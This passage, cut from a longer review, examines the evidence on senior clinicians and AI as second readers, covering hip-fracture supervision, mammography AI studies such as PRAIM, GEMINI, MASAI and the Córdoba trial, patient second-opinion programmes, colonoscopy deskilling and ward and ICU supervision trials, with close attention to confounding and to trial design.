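In the last row, the doctor might also read the remaining alerts more carefully, and then more than two decisions would improve.

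Hospitals can measure the number of alerts, the seconds spent on each and the override rate very well because the software logs them. Observers have reliably counted interruptions from colleagues. Estimates of the time needed to resume a task come from only a few experiments. The added risk of error is much less certain, since the clearest associations between interruptions and errors come from observing drug work, and a five-second pop-up may do less harm than the interruptions in those studies. The logs don't show what share of alerts improve a decision. A clinician who accepted an alert might have made the same decision without it, and one who overrode an alert may still have made a useful check because of it. Measuring that share requires a comparison group that does not receive the alerts.

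Most formal models use an assumed value for c, the burden of asking, or leave it out. The timed studies could supply better figures for some daytime work, but none followed seniors taking calls from juniors at night. A first-year doctor deciding whether to wake the consultant therefore still has to guess at c, and lost sleep may be the largest part of it.

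## Observation of working systems: what happened after cases were sent on

Some hospitals and screening programmes already pass cases to seniors or read them with AI, and their records show what happened to the patients. But nobody assigned those cases at random. A resident fetches the consultant for the patient who looks worst, and a radiologist may open the AI software only for scans that look easy. These reasons for sending a case on also affect the outcome, so a simple comparison of results can be badly misleading.

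Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are very ill. Among the very ill, 20% die under a junior and 15% under a senior. Among the others, 5% die under a junior and 4% under a senior. If seniors treat 160 of the very ill patients and 100 of the others, 28 of their 260 patients die, or 10.8%. Juniors treat the remaining 740, of whom 43 die, or 5.8%. The seniors' death rate is nearly twice as high, even though both groups of patients do better under seniors. Comparing juniors and seniors separately within each group would solve the problem, but only if the records show who was very ill.

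### Who operates on a broken hip

Goh, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture*, followed patients aged 60 or over at 77 NHS hospitals for four months after surgery. They knew who had operated on 24,067 of them. They counted a resident's operation as supervised if a consultant was in the operating theatre, even if the consultant did not take part.

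The hazard ratios in the table compare the rate of deaths or repeat operations in each group with the rate among the consultants' patients. As with an odds ratio, 1 means no difference. The researchers adjusted the ratios for the patient's age, illnesses and earlier quality of life, and for the types of fracture and operation.

| | Consultant operated | Supervised resident | Unsupervised resident |
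|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 12,702 | 8,309 | 3,056 |
| Patients with severe, life-threatening illness (grade IV) | 14.7% | 15.8% | 11.1% |
| Patients with kidney failure beforehand | 6.5% | 9.3% | 6.1% |
| Died within four months | 12.5% | 12.9% | 11.5% |
| Adjusted hazard ratio for death | 1 | 0.92 (0.84 to 1.01) | 0.92 (0.81 to 1.06) |
| Needed another operation | 2.6% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Adjusted hazard ratio for another operation | 1 | 1.29 (1.06 to 1.57) | 0.79 (0.57 to 1.08) |

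Adjusted mortality was similar in all three groups. Repeat operations were most common after supervised residents had operated, less common after consultants had, and least common when residents operated without a consultant present. Compared with patients of supervised residents, patients of unsupervised residents had a hazard ratio of 0.61 for repeat operations and 0.55 for heart attacks.

Outcomes were probably worse with a consultant in the room because consultants stay for the difficult operations and the frail patients, and leave residents alone with simpler ones. In the table, the supervised residents' patients were sicker before surgery, and it is hard to see how a consultant's presence could itself nearly double the rate of heart attacks. A surgeon may also notice frailty or poor bone that the records leave out, and adjustment cannot remove this hidden confounder.

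Missing data could also distort the comparison. The type of operation was unknown for 13.9% of supervised operations but 0.2% of unsupervised ones, and the researchers analysed only complete records.

Goh and colleagues suggest that consultants also operated on the sickest patients, which would make the consultants' results look worse. Their figures only partly support this. The consultants' patients were sicker than those of unsupervised residents, but compared with all the residents' patients, they were slightly younger, had less kidney failure and reported a better quality of life before the injury. If consultants took the hardest cases, most of the difficulty must have been in things the study did not measure.

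The cohort is therefore reassuring about the current system, in which someone judges which operations each resident can do alone. If the adjustment is adequate, the interval for unsupervised residents makes an increase in mortality of more than about 6% unlikely among patients selected in this way. The cohort does not show what would happen if residents operated alone on the patients for whom consultants now stay, and Goh and colleagues warn against reading it that way.

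### PRAIM: a prompt in the German screening programme

A similar problem arose in PRAIM, a breast screening study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites, because radiologists could choose which cases to read with AI. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results. The study used a later version of the Vara software that Leibig and colleagues tested on stored mammograms. As in that earlier study, some of the researchers work for Vara.

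In the German programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman. In PRAIM, the AI scored every mammogram, but only radiologists who opened the AI viewer saw the results. The viewer helped them in two ways:

- **A "normal" tag:** the software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, and the tag was visible in the list of cases before the radiologist opened the images.
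- **A prompt to reconsider:** the software selected the most suspicious 1.5% of examinations but showed nothing at first. If the radiologist judged one of them normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could accept or reject it.

A woman belonged to the AI group if at least one of her two radiologists reported through the AI viewer. Radiologists chose a viewer for each examination, and the tag influenced their choice. Some read all the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as the lack of a zoom function in the AI viewer at first. This left the control group with more of the suspicious examinations. The researchers learned of this from users during the study and had to change their planned analysis.

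They corrected for it with overlap weighting. For each set of radiologists and each tag, they estimated the probability, p, that an examination would be in the AI group. They then weighted each examination in the AI group by 1 − p and each one in the control group by p. If two radiologists used the AI viewer for 90 of 100 examinations tagged normal, the 90 would count as 0.1 each and the other 10 as 0.9 each, so both groups would have a total weight of 9. If the radiologists used the viewer for 50 of the 100, each group would have a total weight of 25. The method therefore balances the groups and gives the most weight to radiologists who often used both viewers.

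| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unweighted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unweighted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After weighting, the AI group had 17.6% more cancers detected (interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and about the same number of recalls. But weighting more than doubled the difference in cancers and reversed the difference in recalls, so the result depends heavily on whether the weights are right.

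Several checks support these findings. Also adjusting for age, breast density and screening round left the 17.6% unchanged. When a placebo replaced the AI, the method found a difference of only 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so a moderate bias remains possible.

The weights also use only two categories, normal and not normal. Among examinations not tagged normal, 3.7% in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group scored high enough for a prompt. Weighting by radiologist may remove that difference, but if it does not, the AI group had slightly more cancers to find. Random assignment, as in the Swedish MASAI trial, avoids this doubt.

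### What each cancer cost in prompts

PRAIM also counted what happened after each prompt, which few studies of alerts do:

| Step | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the AI group | 260,739 | |
| Score high enough for a prompt | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Prompt shown, because a radiologist had judged the examination normal | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the prompt | 1,077 | 48% |
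| Programme recalled the woman | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

The programme showed about 11 prompts for each cancer and recalled 337 women who did not have cancer, or 1.7 for each cancer. These rates are very good by the standards of hospital alerts and compare well with ordinary recalls, since only 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists rejected just over half the prompts, and nobody yet knows how many of the women whose prompts they rejected had a cancer that will appear later.

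Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds reading examinations in the prompt category and 30 seconds reading those the software left unclassified. An extra 69 seconds for each of 11 prompts comes to about 13 minutes per cancer. But radiologists would probably have spent longer on the examinations in the prompt category anyway, because these were the ones the software rated most suspicious. The researchers could not measure reading times in the control group, so there is no figure for similar examinations without a prompt. The 13 minutes also do not include the consensus conferences or the further tests for 541 women.

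The prompt also cannot be credited with finding all 204 cancers. The researchers write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them, but two radiologists read each woman's mammogram. For 59% of the AI group, only one of the two used the AI viewer, and the other might have flagged the same cancer without help. In the study by Leibig and colleagues, a single radiologist missed about 13% of the cancers that the German programme found. At that rate, any one reader would have missed roughly 200 of the 1,679 cancers in PRAIM's AI group, leaving the second reader to find them. Ordinary double reading could therefore have caught many of the 204. Radiologists who know that a prompt will follow may also look less carefully the first time, so some of the cancers found after a prompt may be ones they would once have seen unaided.

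The comparison between the groups is a better guide, because women in the control group also had two readers. The weighted difference of 1.0 cancer per 1,000 women would mean about 260 additional cancers in the AI group (interval about 80 to 440). That figure reflects the effect of the whole AI viewer, including the "normal" tag, and not just the prompt.

The tag may even have led radiologists to miss a few cancers. Among examinations tagged normal, they found 20 cancers in the AI group (13 per 100,000) and 25 in the control group (23 per 100,000), although the AI group had far more such examinations. With only 45 cancers in total, the difference may be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if some radiologists trusted the tag too readily. On the other hand, radiologists found few cancers for the effort of reading these examinations. In the AI group, the programme recalled 1,905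 women whose examinations had the tag, or 95 for each cancer found.

Finding more cancers does not necessarily mean that more women were helped. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. In some women, these cells would never have caused harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. The researchers plan to follow the women for two to three years to see whether fewer cancers appear between screening rounds.

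### GEMINI: senior readers review what only the AI would recall

It is much easier to tell what a second opinion added when it comes after the first decision has been made. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation in the Grampian region of Scotland. Two people read each of 10,889 mammograms without seeing the AI's opinion, and a third settled any disagreement. Two or three senior readers then looked again, with the suspicious areas marked, only if the decision was not to recall the woman and the AI would have recalled her.

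They reviewed 1,345 women in this way, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers. Without the additional review, all 11 women would have received a normal result. Four of the 11 had already been through ordinary arbitration, where a third human opinion had not led to a recall. Seven of the cancers were invasive.

A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch:

| Length of review | Women reviewed | Recalled | Cancers |
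|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Longer reviews ended in recall more often, probably because readers spent more time on worrying images, not because the extra time revealed more. If each review took the midpoint of its time band, the total was about 12 hours, or a little over an hour per cancer. With two or three people at each review, that is two to three hours of senior time per cancer.

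De Vries and colleagues conclude that this use of AI does not increase overall reading time, because about 90% of the reviews took no longer than an ordinary reading. But the reviews were done in addition to the ordinary readings, so the conclusion does not follow. By their own count, the number of readings rises by 6% if one senior reviews each flagged case, and using two or three seniors would double or triple that increase.

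A large part of this work was avoidable. Readers dismissed 1,290 of the flagged cases, more than half of them because the same appearance was visible on earlier mammograms, which the software did not consider. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 women for review and found 10 of the 11 cancers, so the additional 449 reviews and 10 recalls found one more cancer. Whether finding it justified the extra work depends on what else the senior readers could have done with the time.

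Clinics in Hungary had already used the same software in this way. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) reports on two pilots and then routine use. Kheiron, the software's developer, employed some of the researchers in both countries.

| | Additional reviews | Recalled | Cancers | Reviews per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
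| Hungary, first pilot | 396 | 6 | 6 | 66 |
| Hungary, wider pilot (includes cases from the first) | 1,024 | 22 | 13 | 79 |
| Hungary, routine use | 1,186 | 48 | 11 | 108 |
| GEMINI | 1,345 | 55 | 11 | 122 |

As the system spread in Hungary, the number of additional cancers found per 1,000 women fell from 1.6 in the first pilot to 0.7 in routine use. One senior radiologist reviewed the flagged cases in the pilot, and every woman recalled had cancer, compared with 11 of the 48 recalled in routine use. Both rates fell even though the clinics had raised the threshold so that the software flagged fewer cases. The numbers are small, but a hospital that plans its staffing from a pilot may find that detecting each additional cancer takes more work than it expected.

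These systems needed many more reviews per cancer than PRAIM needed prompts, but the ratios are not a fair comparison of efficiency. PRAIM's software selected only 1.5% of examinations, and its 204 cancers include some that a second reader would have found. GEMINI and the Hungarian clinics counted only cancers that the whole ordinary process had missed.

GEMINI's other results come partly from simulation. De Vries and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first reader that a woman was healthy. Together with the senior reviews, this would have raised detection by 10.4%, left recalls almost unchanged and cut human readings by 31% with one senior reader per review, or 19% with three. No reader in the study worked under that arrangement, and a first reader who knows that no colleague will look at the same images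 might read them more carefully or recall more women to be safe.

The live system also failed in ways that would not appear in tests on stored cases. A fault that ended computer sessions after 30 minutes of inactivity kept the images of 4,992 women from reaching the AI. The software could not read another 1,260 examinations because they fell outside its intended use, so the average benefit across everyone who came for screening would be smaller than the reported figures.

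### When the second opinion has no check

In breast screening, further tests can show whether the senior clinician was right to recall a woman. Programmes that offer patients a second opinion on a diagnosis or treatment usually lack such a check, and instead report how often the second opinion differed from the first.

*Evaluation of outcomes from a national patient-initiated second-opinion program* (Meyer, Singh and Graber, 2015) reports that specialists' opinions changed the diagnosis or treatment of more than 40% of the patients who asked for a second opinion. Reviewers judged the effect on treatment to be moderate or major in nearly 31% of cases. The study did not establish how often the specialists were right or whether patients did better. Although 95% of patients were satisfied with the service, only 61% planned to follow the advice.

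The share of diagnoses that second opinions change doesn't show how many changes were corrections and how many were new mistakes. If second opinions changed 15 of 100 diagnoses, they might have corrected 13 wrong ones and replaced 2 right ones with wrong ones, or corrected 7 and replaced 8. This share combines f and b from the rule for one case, even though they have opposite effects on the patient.

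Changes are also common partly because of who seeks a second opinion. Cancer Today reports that only 29% of people with cancer seek one, and that doctors at Stanford recommended at least a minor change for more than half of 657 patients who sought one online. These patients may have had good reason to doubt their first doctor. Similarly, HealthDay's *Second opinion yields different diagnosis for 1 in 5 patients* reports that 21% of 286 patients referred to the Mayo Clinic by physician assistants, nurse practitioners and doctors in primary care received a distinctly different diagnosis. These clinicians presumably referred the cases that puzzled them and kept the plain ones, so 21% is not their general error rate.

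A second opinion can change a patient's treatment without changing the diagnosis. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* (Burger, Westerink and Vrijsen, 2020) reports that, of 173 patients at a clinic in Utrecht, 13% received a new diagnosis and 56% started a new treatment. Some of these patients may have benefited from a new attempt to treat symptoms that the first doctor had diagnosed correctly.

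A published guideline is a firmer standard for judging the first opinion. *Improving the Quality of Care for Cancer Patients through Oncological Second Opinions* made this comparison for 584 patients at a German cancer centre. The first opinion followed the guidelines and was complete in 54.5% of cases, and followed them but was incomplete in another 13.2%. In the remaining third or so, the first doctor's advice departed from the guidelines, though some departures may have suited the patient. The study also reports how long each second opinion took to form, a figure rarely given elsewhere. The median was 225 minutes. This is a different kind of service from a night-time telephone call, and only a serious decision could justify the time.

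Doctors as well as patients can request a second opinion. In the *German second-opinion network for testicular cancer*, urologists sent their treatment plans to one of 31 experts and received an answer within 48 hours. The expert disagreed with the plan in 39.5% of 926 cases, but only about one opinion in six led to a relevant change in therapy. Where they disagreed, the expert's opinion led to less extensive treatment in 28.1% of cases and more extensive treatment in 15.6%. Two years later, 90.4% of the patients were alive without disease progression, but that figure does not show how they would have fared under the original plans.

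### Whether working with AI weakens unaided skill

Comparisons like these usually treat the first clinician's ability as fixed, but a clinician who works beside AI may come to rely on it and do worse when it is off.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for spotting growths in the bowel. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The confidence interval for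 the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. The doctors had plausibly begun to rely on the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which mammogram readers detected less when they expected AI support. The mammogram result also suggests that PRAIM's prompt may have recovered some cancers that radiologists had overlooked because they had the prompt.

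But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors may have been busier. In a commentary, Zhou (2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*) notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they look for growths. Hurried examinations could lower detection without any loss of skill.

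Doctors also found adenomas less often in the examinations done with AI (25.3%) than they had without it a few months earlier. Trials of such software usually show an increase, averaging about 8 percentage points. Either reliance on the AI hurt doctors' performance even while they were using it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which can happen when a high rate is partly luck, but detection fell at all four.

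A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
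|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the last phase compared with the first was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12), adjusted for differences between doctors but not between patients. The Polish estimate, adjusted for both, was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The results may be compatible, because the Polish doctors were using AI on other days throughout the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to a hospital that keeps its AI but has days when the system fails.

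The Norwegian figures are mildly encouraging for juniors. The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, and afterwards they did about as well as before, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between doctors (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). But that estimate did not adjust for their patients being older in the final phase, which makes polyps more likely. The doctors were also still learning, and the final phase came on average about 17 months after the first, so practice could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, too few to show whether AI had changed what they could do alone.

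## Trials that changed who reviews a case

Consultants stay for the difficult hip fractures, and radiologists in PRAIM chose which mammograms to read with AI. In both studies, the choice of cases may explain part of the result. Researchers can avoid this by assigning the reviewer at random or having every case reviewed both ways.

### Seniors on the morning round

*Effect of increased inpatient attending physician supervision on medical errors, patient safety* (Finn, Metlay and Chang, 2018) tested whether closer supervision reduces errors on the general medical wards of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. The nine-month trial included 1,259 patients. According to MDedge, 22 attendings took part over 44 two-week blocks. Each attending worked under two arrangements, in random order. In one, the attending joined the residents' morning work rounds on patients already in hospital. In the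 other, the attending skipped those rounds and discussed the patients with the residents later in the day. The attending saw new patients with the team under both arrangements.

This is a crossover design. It compares each attending with themselves, so a few unusually careful attendings cannot tilt the result.

The researchers counted as errors both preventable adverse events, in which care harmed the patient, and near misses, in which a mistake did no harm. According to MedPath's copy of the trial's registration, *The Effect of Intensive Inpatient Attending Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, five research nurses searched medical records, incident reports and pharmacy logs, and asked the ward nurses for reports. Four doctors then classified each incident without knowing which arrangement had been in force.

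| | Attending available but not on rounds | Attending on rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 patient-days | 107.6 (85.8 to 133.7) | 91.1 (76.9 to 104.0) |
| Time spent discussing established patients | 202 minutes | 202 minutes |
| Time interns (first-year residents) spoke | 64 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Interns who felt efficient | 73% | 55% |
| Interns who felt autonomous | 91% | 72% |
| More senior residents who felt autonomous | 97% | 58% |

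The error rate was 15% lower with the attending on rounds, but the difference could be due to chance. Based on the published intervals, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% fewer errors to 11% more. An attending on rounds is therefore unlikely to halve the error rate, but could still reduce it by a quarter or a third. If the observed difference were real, it would mean about one fewer error for every 13 patients, which many hospitals would want.

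The trial's error count may also understate the benefit. If an attending catches a wrong dose after the intern orders it but before the nurse gives it, the result is a near miss instead of an adverse event. The patient is better off, but the number of errors is the same.

The result also comes from one hospital where a senior already saw every new patient and discussed the others daily. It is weak evidence about wards where the senior first hears of a patient the next morning, or only if the junior calls.

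Healio's *Increased physician supervision does not reduce medical errors* (2018) reports that the additional supervision "hindered resident education", but the evidence is only that interns spoke for nine minutes less and felt less independent. Neither measure shows whether they learned less. Interns may learn more from hearing an attending reason aloud than from talking themselves.

Trainees sometimes respond well to having more senior doctors around. *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* describes a Los Angeles hospital that split some ward teams so that each attending had two or three trainees instead of five. Residents and attendings both rated the teaching and the time for patient care more highly on the smaller teams. Length of stay, readmissions and deaths did not differ, but only 184 patients were on the smaller teams, too few to detect any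 but a large effect. Smaller teams give each resident more of the attending's attention, whereas in Boston the attending joined a round that the residents were used to running themselves.

### A senior in intensive care at night

*A Randomized Trial of Nighttime Physician Staffing in an Intensive Care Unit* (Kerlin, Small and colleagues, 2013) compared two kinds of night cover in a 24-bed unit at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. For a year, the unit switched between them at random, week by week. Three residents worked every night. In some weeks, an intensivist, a senior doctor specialising in intensive care, was also in the unit from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. In the others, the daytime intensivists and fellows were at home and available by telephone.

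The researchers randomised whole weeks because many patients stay for several nights. Randomising single nights would have exposed most patients to both arrangements, making any difference harder to detect.

Among 1,598 patients, those admitted when an intensivist was present did not leave intensive care sooner than the others (discharge rate ratio 0.98, interval 0.88 to 1.09). Of these patients, 19% died in the unit, compared with 18% of the others (relative risk 1.07, interval 0.90 to 1.28). The results were no better for patients admitted at night. The effect on length of stay did not depend on how ill the patients were or how experienced the residents were.

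This trial is more informative than the Boston one because its intervals are narrower. The interval for deaths still includes a 10% reduction, or about 18 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Kerlin and colleagues acknowledge that a senior at night might save a small number of patients and that detecting such an effect would require a much larger study.

The unit expected residents to review every new admission and every critical event with a fellow or an intensivist within one hour, in person or by telephone. On a typical night without a senior in the unit, the intensivists at home received two calls and the fellows another two. An intensivist in the unit typically assessed four new patients and two existing ones. The trial therefore compared a senior at the bedside with a senior on the telephone, under a rule that required the call. It did not test an arrangement in which residents call only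 if they feel unsure, where concern for their reputation or the senior's sleep can keep them from calling.

Daytime staffing may matter too. Kerlin and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 49 American intensive care units. Having an intensivist at night was associated with lower mortality in units where intensivists did not routinely care for patients by day, but not in units where they were always involved by day. In the Pennsylvania unit, intensivists were always involved by day. The comparison was observational, but it fits the idea that another senior doctor adds little where seniors have already made the main decisions.

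Most residents who answered a survey thought the night intensivists improved care and still left them enough autonomy. Only 41 of 91 replied, and Kerlin and colleagues admit that they worded the questions positively. A senior doctor who is there for emergencies may also intrude less than one who joins the morning round.

### What reviews of supervision add

Systematic reviews look more favourable to supervision than these two trials, largely because they include different kinds of evidence. *Does clinical supervision of healthcare professionals improve effectiveness of care* (Snowdon, Leggat and Taylor, 2017) found that supervision improved the process of care in 12 of 14 studies but patients' health in only three of six. None of the three studies that measured patients' experience found an effect.

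Eight of the 17 studies in the review compared the same group before and after supervision began, so other changes during that time could have produced the improvement. Only three were randomised, and none of these involved doctors: one studied therapists treating depression, one studied drug counsellors and one studied nurses in India. Much of the supervision also did not provide a second opinion on the current case. In several studies, a supervisor went over the case with the staff afterwards, which may improve the next patient's care.

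The gains were most consistent in resuscitation and in African clinics. In both, a supervisor can check staff's work against a clear standard, such as how deep to press on the chest or which drugs prevent a mother from passing on HIV. But better technique did not reliably help patients. In one study, resuscitated children were more likely to have a favourable neurological outcome when staff reviewed resuscitations afterwards (odds ratio 2.47, interval 1.05 to 5.78), but in another, adults were not (1.02, 0.70 to 1.48).

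Snowdon and colleagues left out deaths and complications, which an earlier review had covered. In that review, supervision was associated with a lower risk of harm during surgery and other risky procedures. If the association is causal, supervision may help most where a mistake does immediate harm and a senior clinician can take over, and less on a ward round, where the team has hours to notice and correct a poor plan.

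van der Leeuw, Lombarts and colleagues (2012), in *A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes*, covered 97 studies, 43 of which compared residents' patients with those of fully trained doctors. In 31 of the 43, outcomes did not differ significantly, although residents took longer to operate in 12 of these. Sixteen studies bore on supervision: in 14 or so, supervised residents did as well as their seniors, and in two, unsupervised residents did worse. Most of this evidence has the same weakness as the hip-fracture cohort, since seniors choose which patients residents treat. The reviewers themselves suspected this in three studies where the senior doctors' patients did worse.

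### MASAI: one reader or two

In the Swedish MASAI trial, software decided how many radiologists would read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites, and the analysis included 105,915 of them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe what happened in the AI group:

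1. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read examinations with scores from 1 to 9. Two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists were to look at the images first and turn on the marks at the end.
4. For roughly the top 1%, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

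Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read. The same 16 people therefore read for both groups, and the better readers could not end up concentrated in one group.

Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group and 109,692 in the comparison group, a reduction of 44%. These totals match the other published figures if each consensus meeting, where two radiologists discussed a difficult case, counts as two more readings, so the reduction did not come from moving work into meetings. Reading time may not have fallen by as much, because a radiologist who reads alone and then checks the software's marks could take longer over each reading.

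The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one, either because screening missed them or because they were not yet visible. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the comparison group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

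The researchers had set a margin of 20% beforehand, so the AI arrangement would pass if the whole confidence interval lay below 1.20, which it narrowly did. The margin allowed about 0.35 additional interval cancers per 1,000 women. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the results are compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) describes a "12% reduction" in interval cancers. That is the best single estimate, but the trial did not establish a reduction, because the confidence interval includes 1.

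Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The higher sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening (338 compared with 262), since the number of interval cancers differed much less (about 82 compared with 93). Counting both kinds, doctors diagnosed about 65 more cancers in the AI group.

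Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra cancers found in the AI group must be ones that the next screening round would have found or ones that would never have caused illness. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring about the second possibility. The AI group had 53 more invasive cancers, mostly small ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and no increase in low-grade ductal carcinoma in situ, the kind least likely to become dangerous. If the AI led to earlier diagnoses, the AI group should have fewer cancers at the next round.

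### Why routing cannot take the credit

MASAI tested the whole arrangement, not the routing rule alone. Having one fewer reader for more than 90% of mammograms would not normally increase cancer detection, so the rise more plausibly came from the marks, the visible scores or the instruction about the top 1%. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed the scores, hoping radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and look harder at high-risk ones.

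Single reading may even have missed some cancers, and the marks may have made up for the loss. A trial to test this would need four groups: one or two readers according to risk, with and without marks, and two readers for everyone, with and without marks. A programme that copied only the routing rule to save readers' time could not assume it would get MASAI's results.

Other studies give some support to this interpretation. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies, most of them simulations. Where AI decided how many people read each examination, detection was about the same as with ordinary reading (ratio 1.02, interval 0.98 to 1.07). In two before-and-after studies where AI only displayed its findings to radiologists, detection was higher, but the estimate was very imprecise (1.31, 0.90 to 1.91). The two groups are also not fully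 separate, because the first includes early results from MASAI, where radiologists also saw the AI's marks.

Radiologists also had to reject much of what the software flagged. They recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1%, despite the instruction. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, so MASAI cannot show whether trainees would have sorted the alarms equally well.

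### Córdoba: mammograms that nobody read

A Spanish trial used the same software and went further, leaving low-risk mammograms without a human reader. The trial, reported in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), included 31,301 women. Some had ordinary digital mammograms and others had tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin layers.

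| | MASAI | Córdoba |
|---|---|---|
| Scores 1 to 7 | One reader | No reader |
| Scores 8 and 9 | One reader, with marks | Two readers, with AI support |
| Score 10 | Two readers, with marks | Two readers, with AI support |
| Change in number of readings | −44% | −64% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women (AI, standard) | 6.4, 5.0 | 7.3, 6.3 |
| Women recalled (AI, standard) | 2.1%, 1.9% | 5.5%, 4.8% |
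| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (AI, standard) | 1.55, 1.76 | Not comparable |

The Spanish trial assessed each woman's images by both standard double reading and the AI strategy, rather than dividing the women into groups. Using the same women for both makes the comparison much more precise. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that both strategies found the same 174 cancers, while double reading found 24 that the AI strategy missed and the AI strategy found 54 that double reading missed. The cancers found by both don't show which strategy is better, so the comparison rests on 54 against 24, a split that chance would very rarely produce.

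If the totals of 228 and 198 cancers had come from two separate groups of 31,301 women, the difference could easily have been due to chance, because one group might have had more cancers to begin with.

The drawback of the Spanish trial's paired design is that each woman received the benefit of both strategies. If the AI strategy missed a cancer and standard reading found it, the woman was treated, and nobody can know whether it would otherwise have appeared as an interval cancer. MASAI could compare interval cancers because it randomised women to one strategy or the other, so researchers could follow what happened to each group. But pairing made it safer to test a strategy that leaves images unread, since two radiologists were reading them anyway.

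The AI strategy missed 24 cancers. Eleven were in the 19,917 examinations that no human read, a rate of about one in 1,800, and nine of those 11 were in tomosynthesis images. The other 13, more than half, were in examinations that the software passed on to two readers, who missed them despite having AI support.

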